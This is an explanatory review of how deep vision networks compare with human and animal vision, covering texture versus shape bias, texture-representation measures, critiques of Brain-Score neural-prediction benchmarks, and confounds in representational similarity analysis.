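Photographs rarely separate an object's texture from its shape, so a network can classify dogs well by their fur alone. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026) collects images based on 30 psychological findings, some of which separate overall shape from local detail. One set contains silhouettes and line drawings whose top half is mirrored from left to right, which disrupts the overall shape but leaves most local features intact. People become much worse at naming the objects, while networks typically do about as well as before. People can also name objects in line drawings the first time they see any, but networks do poorly unless they have been trained on such drawings.

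Networks that behave this way rely less on overall shape than people do, but they may still have features for it. Suppose a network gives each category 2 points for a matching shape and 3 for a matching texture. Shown the outline of a dog filled with bricks, it answers "wall", by 3 points to 2. Shown a plain silhouette of a dog, it answers "dog", because no other category scores any points. Pictures with conflicting cues show which cue has more weight, and pictures with a single cue show whether that cue is sufficient. Researchers who describe a network as "biased towards texture" need to specify which of these they measured.

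Networks and people can also behave differently even when their visual features are similar. In 2022, Jagadeesh and Gardner described the representation of objects in human visual cortex as "texture-like". If they are right, people's sensitivity to the arrangement of parts must depend on how the brain reads out this representation or on other brain areas. A network with texture-like features could then resemble this part of the brain and still respond differently from a person.

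de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026), in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, compared the perception of textures directly. They started with 5,640 photographs of textures and used three algorithms to make synthetic versions of each. The simplest versions were patterns of black and white squares, and the most complex preserved the colours and much of the appearance of the original. The researchers then asked whether a network represents the different versions consistently. For two sets of activations, A and B, their measure is

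II = (2/N²) · Σ r

where N is the number of images. For each image, the researcher finds its nearest neighbour in A, and r is that neighbour's rank among the image's neighbours in B. If the nearest neighbours always agree, every r is 1 and II is 2/N, or almost 0. If the two sets are unrelated, r averages about N/2 and II is about 1.

CLIP's best layers had 1 − II values of at least 0.9 for the photographs and the two more complex kinds of synthetic texture. Two other vision transformers, DINOv2 and iGPT, showed the same pattern. VGG-19, the only convolutional network tested, had values of about 0.1. The researchers also showed 51 people three textures at once for 200 milliseconds, two of one kind and one of another, and asked which was the odd one out. People easily spotted the simplest kind and tended to confuse the other three. Their accuracy correlated significantly with the scores of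 all three transformers but not with those of VGG-19.

de Paolis and colleagues conclude that transformers may capture human texture perception better than convolutional networks. The evidence for this is limited, because four kinds of texture form only six pairs, so each correlation has six points. The researchers also averaged each transformer's activations over the whole picture and do not describe doing the same for VGG-19. Averaging could matter a great deal. If a synthetic texture changes a unit's activations at four positions from (1, 0, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 1), the average stays at 0.5, but the activations differ at every position. Some of the apparent advantage of transformers might therefore come from how the researchers summarised them.

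### What predicting the brain can show

The best-known evidence that networks resemble the visual system is that their units can be used to predict how neurons respond to images. A researcher shows the same images to an animal and a network, finds the weighted combination of a layer's units that best reproduces each neuron's response, and tests that combination on new images. Brain-Score, a widely used benchmark, ranks networks by the results of such tests.

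Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, argue that a network's good predictions do not show that it uses the same features as the brain. If every dog in the test images is furry and nothing else is, a feature that responds to fur will perfectly predict the activity of a neuron that responds to the shape of dogs. Similarly, a unit that responds to grass can correlate perfectly with dogs if grass appears in every dog image and in no others.

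Biscione and colleagues argue that researchers should manipulate one property at a time and see whether the network and the brain change in the same way. They say Brain-Score often includes data that would allow this, but averages the results across conditions. One of its datasets contains recordings from macaques that saw objects in many sizes, positions and orientations, and another compares photographs with line drawings and other altered images. Biscione and colleagues also cite work by Malhotra and Bowers in which the backgrounds of the images, not the objects, accounted for most of Brain-Score's predictions of V4 and IT.

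Bowers and colleagues also borrow an example from Guest and Martin, in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock although the two work in entirely different ways. The example is a strong objection to inferring a shared mechanism, but a weaker one to inferring shared content, since both clocks represent the time. If the responses of a feature and a neuron still matched when a researcher varied shape, texture and background independently, it would be reasonable to say that they respond to the same property, even if they compute it differently. Benchmarks made of ordinary photographs don't support even this conclusion.

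Closed-loop experiments partly answer the objection because they test predictions on new images designed to have a specific effect. Bashivan and colleagues could not have driven V4 sites beyond their natural levels if their network had only learned pairings irrelevant to those sites, such as dogs and fur. But a successful image may still contain several properties, only one of which matters to the neuron. In their controls, Ding and colleagues removed or replaced one part of the image at a time, which comes closer to what Bowers and colleagues ask for. Brain-Score has also begun to add data from psychological experiments, including three of the 30 in *MindSet*.

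Comparisons can also make similar systems look different. Some researchers avoid fitting weights by comparing similarity matrices, which record how similar the responses to each pair of images are. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that two equally good codes can have different matrices. In the simplest case, four neurons represent a direction. Their preferred directions are 90° apart, and each neuron's activation is max(0, cos θ), where θ is the angle between the stimulus and the neuron's preferred direction.

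If the neurons prefer 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, a stimulus at 0° gives the activations (1, 0, 0, 0) and one at 90° gives (0, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying the two sets of activations neuron by neuron and adding the products gives a similarity of 0. If all the preferred directions turn by 45°, each stimulus activates two neurons at about 0.71. The two stimuli share one of these neurons, so their similarity is 0.71², or about 0.5. The direction can be recovered perfectly from either set of neurons, so the difference between the similarity matrices doesn't reflect a difference in what the neurons can represent. This holds only if no direction is special for the task, which may not be true of natural images, where upright objects are much more common than inverted ones.

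### Whether stronger networks are closer to animals

For several years, networks that classified images more accurately also better predicted the responses of neurons in the primate visual system, but beyond a certain accuracy, further improvement no longer brings better predictions. Benchmark rankings also depend on what researchers compare. De Paolis and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that how well convolutional networks represent textures is unrelated to standard measures of their resemblance to biological vision. Feather and colleagues found no reliable relation between such measures and people's recognition of metamers.

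Which networks best match visual cortex also depends on the animal. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* (2023) reports that the best models of mouse vision are comparatively shallow networks that learn without labels from low-resolution images. They predicted a mouse's responses 90% as well as another mouse's responses did, compared with 56% for VGG-16, a deeper network that uses sharper images. Mice have poor eyesight and don't need to make distinctions as fine as those between dog breeds, so there is little reason to expect a network built to make them to resemble the mouse visual system.

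The most accurate predictions increasingly come from networks trained on neural recordings, according to *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. These networks are useful for experiments like those of Ding and colleagues, but their success does not show whether learning to recognise objects leads to the same features as evolution and experience. They are also not necessarily easier to understand than the brain. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (2025) notes that simple models often explain what a neuron responds to better than complex models that predict its responses more accurately.

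Little of this evidence concerns the strongest current networks. Muratore and colleagues studied VGG-16, a 2014 design. Jacob and colleagues also used it for their main results, though they found much the same in several other feedforward networks of the time. The networks' shortcomings, such as poor handling of partly hidden objects, may be limits of that generation of networks and their training. Researchers would need to repeat the tests on recent transformers to find out.
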